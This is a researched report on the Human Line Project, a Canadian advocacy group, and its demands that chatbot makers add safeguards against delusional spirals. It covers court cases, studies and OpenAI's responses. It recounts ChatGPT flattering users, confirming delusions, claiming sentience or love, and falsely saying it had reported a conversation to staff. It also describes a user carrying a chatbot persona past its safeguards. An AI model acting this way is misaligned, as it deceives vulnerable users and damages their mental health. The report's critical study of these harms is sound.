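# The Human Line Project's demands of AI companies for emotional safeguards

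## The Human Line Project and how it put its demands forward

The Human Line Project is a Canadian support and advocacy group for people who became delusional during long conversations with AI chatbots, and for their families. Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach and house flipper from Trois-Rivières, Quebec, started it in 2025. The group runs an online community and collects accounts of harm. It wants chatbot developers to adopt emotional safeguards, which are design features and rules that keep a chatbot from damaging its user's mental state. Most of its public criticism concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

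### Sycophancy and the delusional spiral

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users whether or not they are right. A sycophantic chatbot may give a wrong answer because the user expects it, or leave a plainly flawed belief unchallenged. Training is part of the cause, because developers adjust language models towards replies that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company later acknowledged that the new signal had weakened the one holding sycophancy in check, and said it had rolled the update back. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, filed against OpenAI in November 2025 on behalf of Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, quotes that admission at length.

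A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. The user suggests an idea, and the chatbot praises it and adds something. The user takes the addition as confirmation and starts the next message from a bolder claim. Memory makes this worse. In April 2025 OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's ability to draw on details from past conversations, so opening a new chat no longer meant starting afresh. The press often calls these spirals "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. According to Futurism's *Reality Check*, members of the project's support group call the two kinds of member "spiralers" and "friends and family".

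### How the project began

In March 2025, a relative of Brisson's was using ChatGPT to help write a book. He was in his fifties and, by Brisson's account, had no history of mental illness. Within six days he believed that the chatbot was conscious, and he asked Brisson to help market what he saw as a breakthrough. Brisson tried to dispel the belief by questioning the chatbot about love and consciousness, but each answer convinced the relative further. The relative stopped speaking to the rest of the family. Brisson's mother called the police, who found that he seemed not to have eaten or slept for days and took him to a psychiatric hospital. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) describes screenshots of messages he sent from the ward, telling the chatbot, which went by the name AlisS, that he faced 21 days inside. AlisS called him "my love" and promised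 never to leave. He went home in mid-April and now accepts that the chatbot caused his psychosis, though he still uses ChatGPT occasionally.

Brisson looked for similar stories and found them mostly on Reddit. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week and that about ten replied, including six cases of death or hospitalisation. Patriquin reports that Brisson eventually sent questionnaires to over 100 people and that the project launched at the end of March. Futurism dates the founding to the summer, perhaps because the support group formed later.

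In November 2025 the Human Line Project had about 15 employees and volunteers. Brisson and his vice-president, Benjamin Dorey, had funded it with $65,000 of their savings and expected to spend another $350,000 over the following year. The members' chat had outgrown Reddit and moved to Discord, a group messaging platform, where peer support became the main activity. The moderators tell members that the group does not replace therapy.

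### Allan Brooks's three weeks

Brooks, who became the project's first employee in September 2025, is also its best-known case. He is a recruiter in Ontario who was 48 when he sued. He had no diagnosis of mental illness and had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. The account below comes from the complaint his lawyers wrote to win the lawsuit, though it reproduces many of the messages.

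In May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms and got an ordinary, correct answer. He then remarked that existing mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Within a week it recommended a paid subscription so that they could work "almost like lab partners", and Brooks bought one. Over the following days the conversation produced a theory that numbers are not static but "emerge" over time. ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and reported that simulations of it had worked. It then told Brooks that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private communications.

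By his lawyers' count, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, once asking outright whether he sounded delusional, and it affirmed the discovery every time. When he mentioned that his brother suspected mania, ChatGPT replied that his brother had not been there for the whole process. Brooks spent more than 300 hours using ChatGPT in 21 days, about 14 hours a day, and forgot to eat. He sent warnings, which ChatGPT helped to draft, to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others. When nobody answered, ChatGPT replied that a security agency was probably watching him.

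Brooks stopped believing in his discoveries when he described them to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero. This does not show that Gemini is safer than ChatGPT, because Gemini assessed the finished theory in a new conversation, without having helped develop it. A new ChatGPT session without memory might have done as well.

Brooks then tried to report what had happened. ChatGPT told him that it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI's safety staff, which was false, since users cannot trigger a human review that way. He also emailed the company. After several automated replies, a support agent wrote that his experience went beyond ordinary errors and pointed to "a critical failure in the safeguards" that OpenAI aims to build.

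### What the case counts can show

By late November 2025 the project had documented more than 240 cases, according to Patriquin. On 26 January 2026 Brisson told the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics of 300 cases of psychosis, with 82 hospitalisations and a dozen deaths (*Evidence*, 2026). That count is more than ten months old and presumably too low, since Brooks was still taking in new members when The Hustle published *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, some time after April 2026.

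The way the project finds cases limits what its figures can show. Staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for stories of harm and send questionnaires to the people affected or to worried relatives. They ask whether the person has lost a job or been hospitalised, whether they believe the AI is alive, and how their behaviour has changed. The count excludes people who chat for years without trouble. It also misses people still deep in a spiral who see nothing to report, unless a relative writes in for them. The 82 hospitalisations in 300 cases, a little over a quarter, therefore give some indication of how serious the reported cases are, but not of how likely a given spiral is to end in hospital. Dividing 300 by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users gives one case in roughly 2.7 million, but this isn't a reliable rate either, because nobody knows what share of all cases reaches the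 project.

One saved transcript can establish that a harm occurred, such as a chatbot endorsing a delusion for weeks despite the user's own doubts. It is harder to establish that the chatbot caused the illness. Some people who become psychotic while using ChatGPT would have become psychotic anyway, and without a comparison group, a collection of cases cannot distinguish them from people whose psychosis the chatbot caused. Brooks's case does suggest a causal role, because he had no known psychiatric history, the content of his belief developed within the chat, and he stopped believing it soon after an outside check. Many of the 300 cases may be less clear.

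OpenAI can estimate how common these signs of distress are among all its users, which the project cannot. Brooks's lawyers cite its October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, more than a million, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. Brisson gave the committee somewhat different figures, also attributed to OpenAI, of 540,000 people a week discussing psychotic ideas and 2.5 million discussing suicidal ones. Both sets of figures measure distress that appears in conversations, whatever its cause, so they don't show how many people ChatGPT made ill.

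### The demands and the routes

No single published list of the project's demands seems to exist. Pieced together from Brisson's testimony and Patriquin's interviews, they come to this:

- Developers should change how their systems interact with people, which Patriquin gives as the project's overall goal.
- They should study a model's effects before release, as drug makers do; Brisson put this to the committee.
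- Users should learn how often chatbots make things up and how far training tilts them towards pleasing answers. This, too, comes from Brisson's testimony.
- Companies should disclose the limits of their systems and what they do not yet understand, Brisson told the same session.
- Governments should regulate, because Brisson does not trust the companies to regulate themselves.
- Someone should fund research on emotional harm. Brisson raised this when a member of Parliament, Gurbux Saini, asked how Canada should hold companies responsible for emotional manipulation.

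These are broad. The more exact demands, including one about users in crisis, come from Brooks's lawyers.

Brisson expects change to start in the courts and lead to government rules. He compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which he said ignored reports about their product until it cost them money. That explains why the project put effort into lawsuits so early. Brisson contacted Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project in Washington, the same month his relative fell ill. Jain was already suing Character.AI, another chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old boy. She told Patriquin that she first checked whether Brisson was legitimate, and that they took a while to work out how they might collaborate. The project then referred people to her, including Brooks.

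The group got publicity more easily. The Times and CNN have mentioned it, the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr has filmed Brisson for a documentary, and the Discord moderators invited reporters and researchers onto the server to meet members willing to talk. Researchers are drawn to the group's data. Brisson told the committee that work on emotional harm had so far relied on hypotheses, while his group had records of real conversations. The group has worked with Zeynep Tüfekçi at Princeton and with Jared Moore at Stanford, where a team published a study of 19 users' chat logs in 2026 with the project's help.

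The project began addressing lawmakers later. On 20 January 2026, Michigan Public still described advocacy as something Brisson wanted to expand into. Six days later he drove to Ottawa on bad winter roads and missed the first hour of the hearing. He testified in the second hour alongside Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had analysed part of Brooks's transcript, and Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI. Adler and Miotti spoke mainly about superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at everything. Most of the questions were about that too, which left a modest share of the hour for Brisson's subject. He closed by urging people to read the conversations themselves, because in his view nobody had grasped the level of manipulation in them.

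### Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 6 November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits in California against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, including Brooks's. The Human Line Project referred Brooks and employs him, but it is not a party to his suit, and the suit's demands are not necessarily the project's.

Brooks wants damages and the return of his subscription fees. He also asks for an injunction, a court order that would bind OpenAI's conduct towards everyone. It would require the company to:

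- change ChatGPT's design to lessen psychological dependency;
- alert a user's emergency contacts when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs;
- prohibit false and misleading advice;
- display prominent warnings about dependency;
- stop marketing ChatGPT as a productivity tool without safety disclosures;
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor;
- disclose its internal safety testing every year.

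Elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers make the more drastic request that OpenAI delete models and training data built from conversations with Brooks and other users that it obtained "without appropriate safeguards". They argue that safer designs were possible, since ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics and could have cut off a delusional conversation in the same way. The comparison makes their case look slightly stronger than it is, because a request for lyrics is easy to recognise, while a delusion about number theory can look for days like the work of an enthusiastic amateur. No developer can guarantee that a language model will never give false advice, so a court would also have to read the item on false advice loosely.

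Parts of the complaint also seem to come from a related case. Its final request names the plaintiff as "Allan Madden", and one passage mentions the loss of "her job and apartment"; Hannah Madden is another of the seven plaintiffs. The orders therefore probably reflect what the lawyers want from OpenAI across several suits.

OpenAI's main argument in court is that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that a product was defective but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If the judge accepts OpenAI's argument, Brooks loses two of his five claims and has to rely on negligence and California's unfair competition law. OpenAI's terms of use also cap its liability at $100 or whatever the user has paid,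 whichever is greater. Brooks's lawyers argue that those terms are unconscionable.

Brooks's case has moved slowly. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for a single judge to handle the ChatGPT suits together, and OpenAI supported the request. Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court agreed on 3 February 2026. *Order Re* (2026) joined Brooks's suit with eleven others and paused them all until a coordinating trial judge took over. That judge is now Ethan Schulman, and the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal. Brooks's lawyers added three in October, according to an announcement by Tech Justice Law (2026), as the organisation is now called. The Hustle reported that Brooks was still waiting for news of his suit.

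### Direct contact with developers

Brisson has made one public statement about dealing with the companies face to face. "We spoke directly with AI creators", he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, adding that even they did not know what was going on inside the systems. He did not say who they were, when they spoke, or whether he had asked them for anything. He could have meant a formal meeting with a developer, or equally conversations with individual engineers or with people such as Adler, who had left OpenAI at the end of 2024 and had read some of the project's transcripts.

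Neither Brisson's testimony nor Patriquin's profile mentions a letter from the project to OpenAI, Google or any other developer, or a meeting with one. Brooks emailed OpenAI support, but he wrote as a customer reporting his own experience. OpenAI and Google helped fund the Stanford study, according to The Hustle, but funding a university's research does not amount to answering the people whose chat logs it uses.

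## Stopping chatbots from confirming delusions

Most of the project's cases involve a chatbot that agreed with something it should have questioned. Brisson told the House of Commons of Canada that ChatGPT had professed to be conscious, and had told his relative that his family did not believe in him and only ChatGPT did. To Patriquin he compared chatbots to cults, because they cut users off from relatives by persuading them of their own genius or righteousness. Brisson put these points as complaints. Turned into a rule, they come to this. A chatbot should not:

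- endorse a false belief that the user holds in earnest;
- tell users that they are chosen or uniquely gifted;
- claim to be conscious or in love;
- set users against their family.

The project's research partners at Stanford go further, recommending in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) that general-purpose chatbots express no romantic or even platonic interest in users. They also mention a December 2025 letter in which 42 US state attorneys general asked developers for safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

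A chatbot can follow the rule and still be warm and discuss the subject. If a user thinks his neighbours are spying on him, it can sympathise with his fear, ask how he is sleeping, and say plainly that it has seen no evidence of spying. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) cites clinical work suggesting that flat contradiction often fails with delusions. So the chatbot has to keep talking without agreeing, which is harder to build than a refusal.

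The rule also does not depend on whether a machine could be conscious. A language model learns to write about feelings from text by people who have them, so its declaration of love is poor evidence that it feels love.

### How training and long conversations produce agreement

A developer trains a language model to predict text and then adjusts it with human feedback. People rate or compare replies, and the developer trains a second model to predict their ratings, then adjusts the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that most of these ratings capture what people like in the short term, which may not be in their long-term interest. Someone who has just explained a new theory of numbers will probably prefer "this is a breakthrough" to "your second step is wrong". Over many such ratings, the adjustments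 favour agreement without any engineer intending it. Adler told the Canadian committee that OpenAI had wanted a system people would enjoy talking to and had not meant it to amplify whatever they said.

Long conversations add to the problem. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it calls a theory revolutionary in one message, it draws on that verdict when writing the next. Mehta and colleagues estimated this effect in the logs of 19 users who had become delusional. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then fitted a model in which every delusional message raises the odds of later ones by an amount that fades.

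The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but halved in under half a turn, while the chatbot's weaker influence on the user lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's influence on itself was greater in total than either. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, and for about a quarter of the chatbot's messages it raised those odds more than sevenfold. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test both whether a chatbot avoids endorsing delusions and whether it can recover after endorsing one.

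That advice seems sound even if the estimates are too high. They may be too high because the model estimates influence from the order of messages, and messages in a conversation that stays on one subject will be similar anyway. An experiment could separate the effect of influence from that of a shared subject, but inducing delusions in people would be unethical.

ChatGPT's memory can carry a delusion into new conversations. One of the Stanford participants did this by hand. They asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. Neither Stanford paper separates the effect of memory from that of long conversations.

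### The Stanford chat logs

Moore and colleagues gathered some of their logs through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. They advertised it on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth, and journalists referred some people. The Human Line Project passed on other logs, with the users' consent and identifying details removed. The team left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusion. That left 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o in 81% of cases.

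After reading samples of the logs, the team defined 28 codes for things users and chatbots do. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. A message counted if it scored at least seven, or nine for some codes. To check the results, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code, and Gemini's labels matched the majority of theirs 78% of the time. Agreement varied widely between codes, as the last column shows.

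| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
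| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |

The figures on sentience and romance are the most reliable. The code for sentience is broad, since "I love you" and "I wanted this to happen" both count, but human readers nearly always agreed with Gemini about when it applied. The figure for grand significance, which is closest to the complaint that chatbots tell users they are chosen, is probably much too high, because human readers rejected most of the flagged messages they checked. The readers also often disagreed with one another.

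The figure for sycophancy is also less informative than it looks. Moore and colleagues put it above 80% of chatbot messages in one place and above 70% in another, and both figures include messages that just restate what the user said, as a good listener might. The figure for endorsed delusions is more useful. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 29.4% of their messages, nearly twice the 15.5% rate in users' own messages.

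After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, they continued for more than 50% longer. Such messages may hold people's attention, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and draw out more of them.

None of the 28 codes covers turning a user against family, so the evidence for that part of the demand comes from individual cases. *Canada Policy Testimony 4/15/2026* (Moore, Lin and Ong, 2026) describes how, before the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged him to break off contact with his family.

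Like the project's own case count, the study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether praise in 65% of messages is unusual for ChatGPT, how often spirals happen, or whether the behaviours it counted caused them. Moore was suitably careful in telling Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

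### What OpenAI changed

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the fullest account of OpenAI's decisions, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received a series of odd emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

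OpenAI was then preparing an update to GPT-4o. Engineers built many candidate versions and tested the best few on some users. Those users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH flattered people and prolonged conversations too much. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it.

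OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time, although it had publicly said it wanted to avoid it and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. Adler told the Canadian committee that he had run such tests himself for less than a dollar. The model's sycophancy may have been an accident of training, as he said, but OpenAI released HH after its own staff had warned about it.

Withdrawing HH solved less than it seemed to. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, and kept it because the company didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. But Altman implied in his post about the last couple of updates that GG was also too sycophantic. Neither of the cases that shaped the Human Line Project began during the few days HH was available. Brisson's relative fell ill before its release, and Brooks's spiral started after its withdrawal.

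A bigger change came in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the group Common Sense Media compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, but unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

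These results are encouraging, but the weakness the psychiatrists found matters a good deal because delusional spirals are long conversations. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in their GPT-5 logs, but had too little data to compare the models. All of these tests covered models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about what OpenAI offers now.

OpenAI then faced commercial pressure to loosen its safeguards. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could relax its restrictions, and OpenAI gave users a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one. That month the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

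### What Anthropic measured

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used software that summarises conversations without showing them to researchers. One of their measures, "reality distortion potential", covers conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these cases, Claude validated stories of persecution or claims to a grand spiritual identity, with words such as "CONFIRMED".

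This rate covers a much broader group of users than the Stanford percentages, which count messages from people already known to have been harmed. The two are therefore not comparable, and this rate gives a better idea of how unusual such conversations are. However, it measures a risk that the researchers judged from single transcripts, so it doesn't show how many people came to believe something false.

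The same researchers found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. They also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the more distorting answer higher. This is the clearest evidence that training on approval can reward the behaviour the project objects to, and it comes from a different company's product. Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases of every kind the team tracked became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

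Google's Gemini helped Brooks out of his spiral, but the Stanford researchers testified that Jon Ganz, aged 49, became obsessed with it and believed he was using it to make scientific discoveries. He has been missing since he drove into a storm in April 2025.

### A religious belief

A rule against endorsing false beliefs requires a way to tell which beliefs are false. Brooks himself has raised the example of religion, asking how anyone can say that a religious belief is wrong.

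Moore and colleagues dealt with this by telling Gemini not to count a widespread belief as a delusion, whether or not it is true. Their examples were astrology and the better-known religions. This is workable, but it makes the exemption depend on how many people hold a belief. One participant tried to create a church and wrote as a prophet uniting figures from several religions. A founder of one of today's large religions might have looked much the same in a chat log. Mehta and colleagues warn that software may easily mislabel religious statements, and they advise against using theirs for automated enforcement.

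A chatbot can avoid much of the difficulty by making fewer judgments about religious claims. It can discuss a faith in the believer's own terms without deciding whether God exists or answers prayers. It should not add revelations of its own, for instance by confirming that God has chosen this user or that a divine being is speaking through the chat, because it has no grounds for either claim.

A chatbot can also consider how a belief is affecting the person. Mehta and colleagues note that mild delusional beliefs are fairly common, and that the clinically serious ones differ in how much they preoccupy and distress people and how firmly people hold them. Someone who has stopped sleeping to receive messages needs help whether or not the messages are real. Some believers come from churches where personal revelation is ordinary, and they may resent a chatbot that won't affirm theirs, but that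 seems an acceptable drawback.

### A mathematical discovery

Delusions about mathematical discoveries have become harder to address, because a chatbot can no longer truthfully tell an amateur that nobody makes major discoveries by chatting with it. AI systems now produce new proofs, including proofs of famous open problems, and an untrained user might come away with a real result. Automatically discouraging these users would also mislead people.

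Other people and programs can check mathematics. A chatbot can distinguish between an idea, a conjecture and a proof, and report only the calculations it has run. If the user has a formal proof, a proof-checking program can verify each step, although it can't tell whether the result is new or important. If the user claims that a method breaks encryption based on factoring, they can test it on a large number that someone else chose. ChatGPT instead told Brooks that simulations of his theory had worked.

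An example in the Stanford codebook shows how a chatbot can get around even a good test. After a run failed to produce a factor, the chatbot replied that this did not make the idea wrong and that they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification". The first claim is defensible, since researchers often persist after a failed test, but the second presents the failure as progress. The chatbot should have agreed with the user beforehand on what result would count against the idea, and then kept to that standard.

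### Adults who want a warm companion

OpenAI's staff argued about AI companionship before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for making AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some employees thought this was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted.

There are good reasons to hold the second view. Severe distortion seems to be rare, and a strict rule would take something away from many people who know they are talking to software. Sharma and colleagues accept that users' higher ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to an AI, and they don't treat deference as harmful in itself.

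In principle, a chatbot can be warm without making false claims. It can joke, or remember a job interview and ask how it went, without professing love. In practice, warmth and false claims are hard to separate. Moore and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Heavy use is also a concern. In research by OpenAI and MIT that included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely people use it more.

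A better reply is that an adult who chooses a fictional lover has not agreed to lose track of the fiction. One Stanford participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a character. Another started by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. It therefore seems reasonable to allow romantic role play between adults and chatbots, provided the chatbot drops the role once the user appears to take it as real. Chatbots may not be good at noticing that moment, which is a reason to prefer the simpler ban that Moore and colleagues propose for general-purpose products. In their testimony to the Canadian Senate, Moore, Lin and Ong suggested regulating companion chatbots separately.

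## Detecting a crisis and referring the user to help

A chatbot can stop agreeing with a delusion and still leave the user without help. Some campaigners therefore also want chatbots to respond properly to a crisis, meaning signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That involves:

- noticing the signs;
- changing the conversation, so that the chatbot no longer feeds the belief or the despair;
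- bringing in human help, such as a relative, a doctor or a crisis line.

The Human Line Project itself has said little in public about detecting crises or referring users to help. Brisson told the House of Commons of Canada about hospitalisations and deaths, but he did not ask for crisis detection. The project's allies have been more specific. Brooks's lawyers want ChatGPT to alert emergency contacts. Moore, Lin and Ong asked the Canadian Senate to make companies publish how they refer users in a mental health crisis, to designate a trusted outside evaluator, or both. Adler, who is independent of the project, made his own recommendations.

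### Why a delusion is harder to detect

When someone writes that they want to die, that single message can be enough to reveal a crisis, and software can learn the usual wording. Delusions are often harder to detect from one message. Many of Brooks's messages could have come from a healthy hobbyist, and the warning signs, such as his growing claims and long hours online, emerged only over days. Software that judges each message separately would miss most of these signs. People in a manic state may also feel wonderful, so software that looks for distress may find none.

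The chatbot is poorly placed to detect a crisis because it bases each reply on a conversation that has already gone wrong. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) reports that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said chatbots can struggle to recognise when a long conversation has become absurd. Anthropic was working on having Claude express concern when it detects mood shifts or grandiose thoughts in a user.

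An article from McGill University describes a test in which researchers fed Google's Gemini subtle delusions. By the end, the imagined user was clearly in danger and said they were setting out to share their message with the world. Gemini wished them "profound clarity, inspiration, and an unobstructed heart and mind".

### Adler's analysis of Brooks's transcript

Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and helped create its moderation tool, which scans text for harmful content. In October 2025, with Brooks's permission, he published an analysis of Brooks's whole exchange with ChatGPT, which was more than a million words long. He ran ChatGPT's replies through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which OpenAI had developed in research with MIT and released publicly earlier that year. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users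 Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming Brooks's "uniqueness".

These rates describe ChatGPT's behaviour and can't establish that Brooks was ill. Before using them as an alarm, OpenAI would need to know how often the same classifiers mark harmless conversations, since a chatbot helping with a wedding speech probably agrees with the user often too. But if a chatbot has agreed with nearly everything for two weeks, OpenAI can correct the chatbot without diagnosing the user. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

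Adler also looked at ChatGPT's false claim to have reported the conversation. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT replied that phrases such as "I've been manipulated" automatically triggered a critical flag and that safety staff would review the session. ChatGPT cannot see whether OpenAI's systems have flagged a conversation. Adler found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to report conversations since he left, but it had not. Such a false promise may be worse than silence, because someone who thinks staff are already dealing with the problem has less reason to call anyone else.

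When Brooks emailed OpenAI's support team to say that ChatGPT had harmed him psychologically, one reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Adler faulted the team for not passing the case to OpenAI's Trust and Safety staff.

Adler's recommendations, as Nolan and Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, report them, are mostly cheap. Companies should:

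- stop misleading users about what a chatbot can do;
- staff support teams with people trained to handle reports like Brooks's;
- use the safety tools they have already built;
- nudge users in long sessions to stop and start a new conversation.

The last of these would work less well with ChatGPT's memory switched on. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

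### How many users are in crisis

The estimates that Brooks's lawyers cite, 0.07% of weekly users for psychosis or mania and 0.15% for suicidal planning, come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. OpenAI wrote guides to what each kind of crisis looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and estimated how often such conversations occur in real use. It also estimated that 0.15% of users seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT.

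The post gives only percentages. The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these come to 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for suicide.

Brisson's figure of 540,000 for psychosis is therefore close to what OpenAI's percentages imply, but his 2.5 million for suicide is about twice as high. He may have added the 1.2 million users who seemed too attached to ChatGPT, which would give 2.4 million, but those users are not necessarily suicidal, and some people belong to both groups. He also spoke of people discussing "suicidal ideation", which is broader than planning or intent. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of ideation or intent, but did not say how many users write them. The number of users who discuss suicidal ideation could be well above 1.2 million, but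 Brisson was wrong to attribute the 2.5 million figure to OpenAI.

All of these numbers are imprecise. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms for its detection system to catch enough real cases. It has since said its estimates "come with uncertainty" and may change significantly, according to the Pulitzer Center.

### The problem of false alarms

False alarms matter because crises are rare. Suppose that 0.07% of users are in crisis in a given week, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

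| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Not in crisis | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,658 | 989,342 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags about 10,660 people, of whom only 665 (about 6%) are in crisis. Most of the rest are healthy people who wrote something that looked alarming, such as a novelist working on a breakdown scene or a nurse asking about symptoms. With 800 million users, the detector would flag 8.5 million people a week. If each review took five minutes, OpenAI would need nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers.

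More evidence makes flags much more reliable. If a second check of the same quality made its errors independently of the first, about 730 people would remain flagged, and 86% of them would be in crisis. Real checks are not independent, since both may well flag the novelist by mistake. Still, the potential improvement is a good reason to watch how a conversation develops over days before doing anything drastic.

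A raw count from this hypothetical detector would have exceeded 1% of users, so OpenAI's own detector must be more selective, or the company must have corrected its count for errors. Because OpenAI's post gives no error rates, outsiders can't tell how many people in crisis its detector misses.

A single accuracy figure would not show how well a company detects users in crisis. At the hearing where Brisson and Adler testified, a member of Parliament cited OpenAI's claim, made in the lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, that its moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. If accuracy means the share of all judgments that are correct, a detector that never flagged anyone would score slightly higher, because 99.85% of users show no explicit sign of suicidal planning in a given week. Adler, who had helped build the tool, answered that companies like to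 talk about what their guardrails can do, which differs from what happens in practice.

When a signal is weak, the chatbot should respond in a way that does little harm if the signal is wrong. It can ask how the user is sleeping, suggest a break or stop praising the user's theory. With stronger evidence, it can say that it is worried and suggest calling a particular friend or doctor. Whiteside, a clinician interviewed by Psychiatric Times (2025), recommended a similar approach for suicidal users. The chatbot would first judge whether the person plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go, and would encourage human contact more strongly as distress rises. Whiteside also wanted chatbot companies to help fund crisis lines so that someone is available to answer calls.

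### When the chatbot refuses to continue

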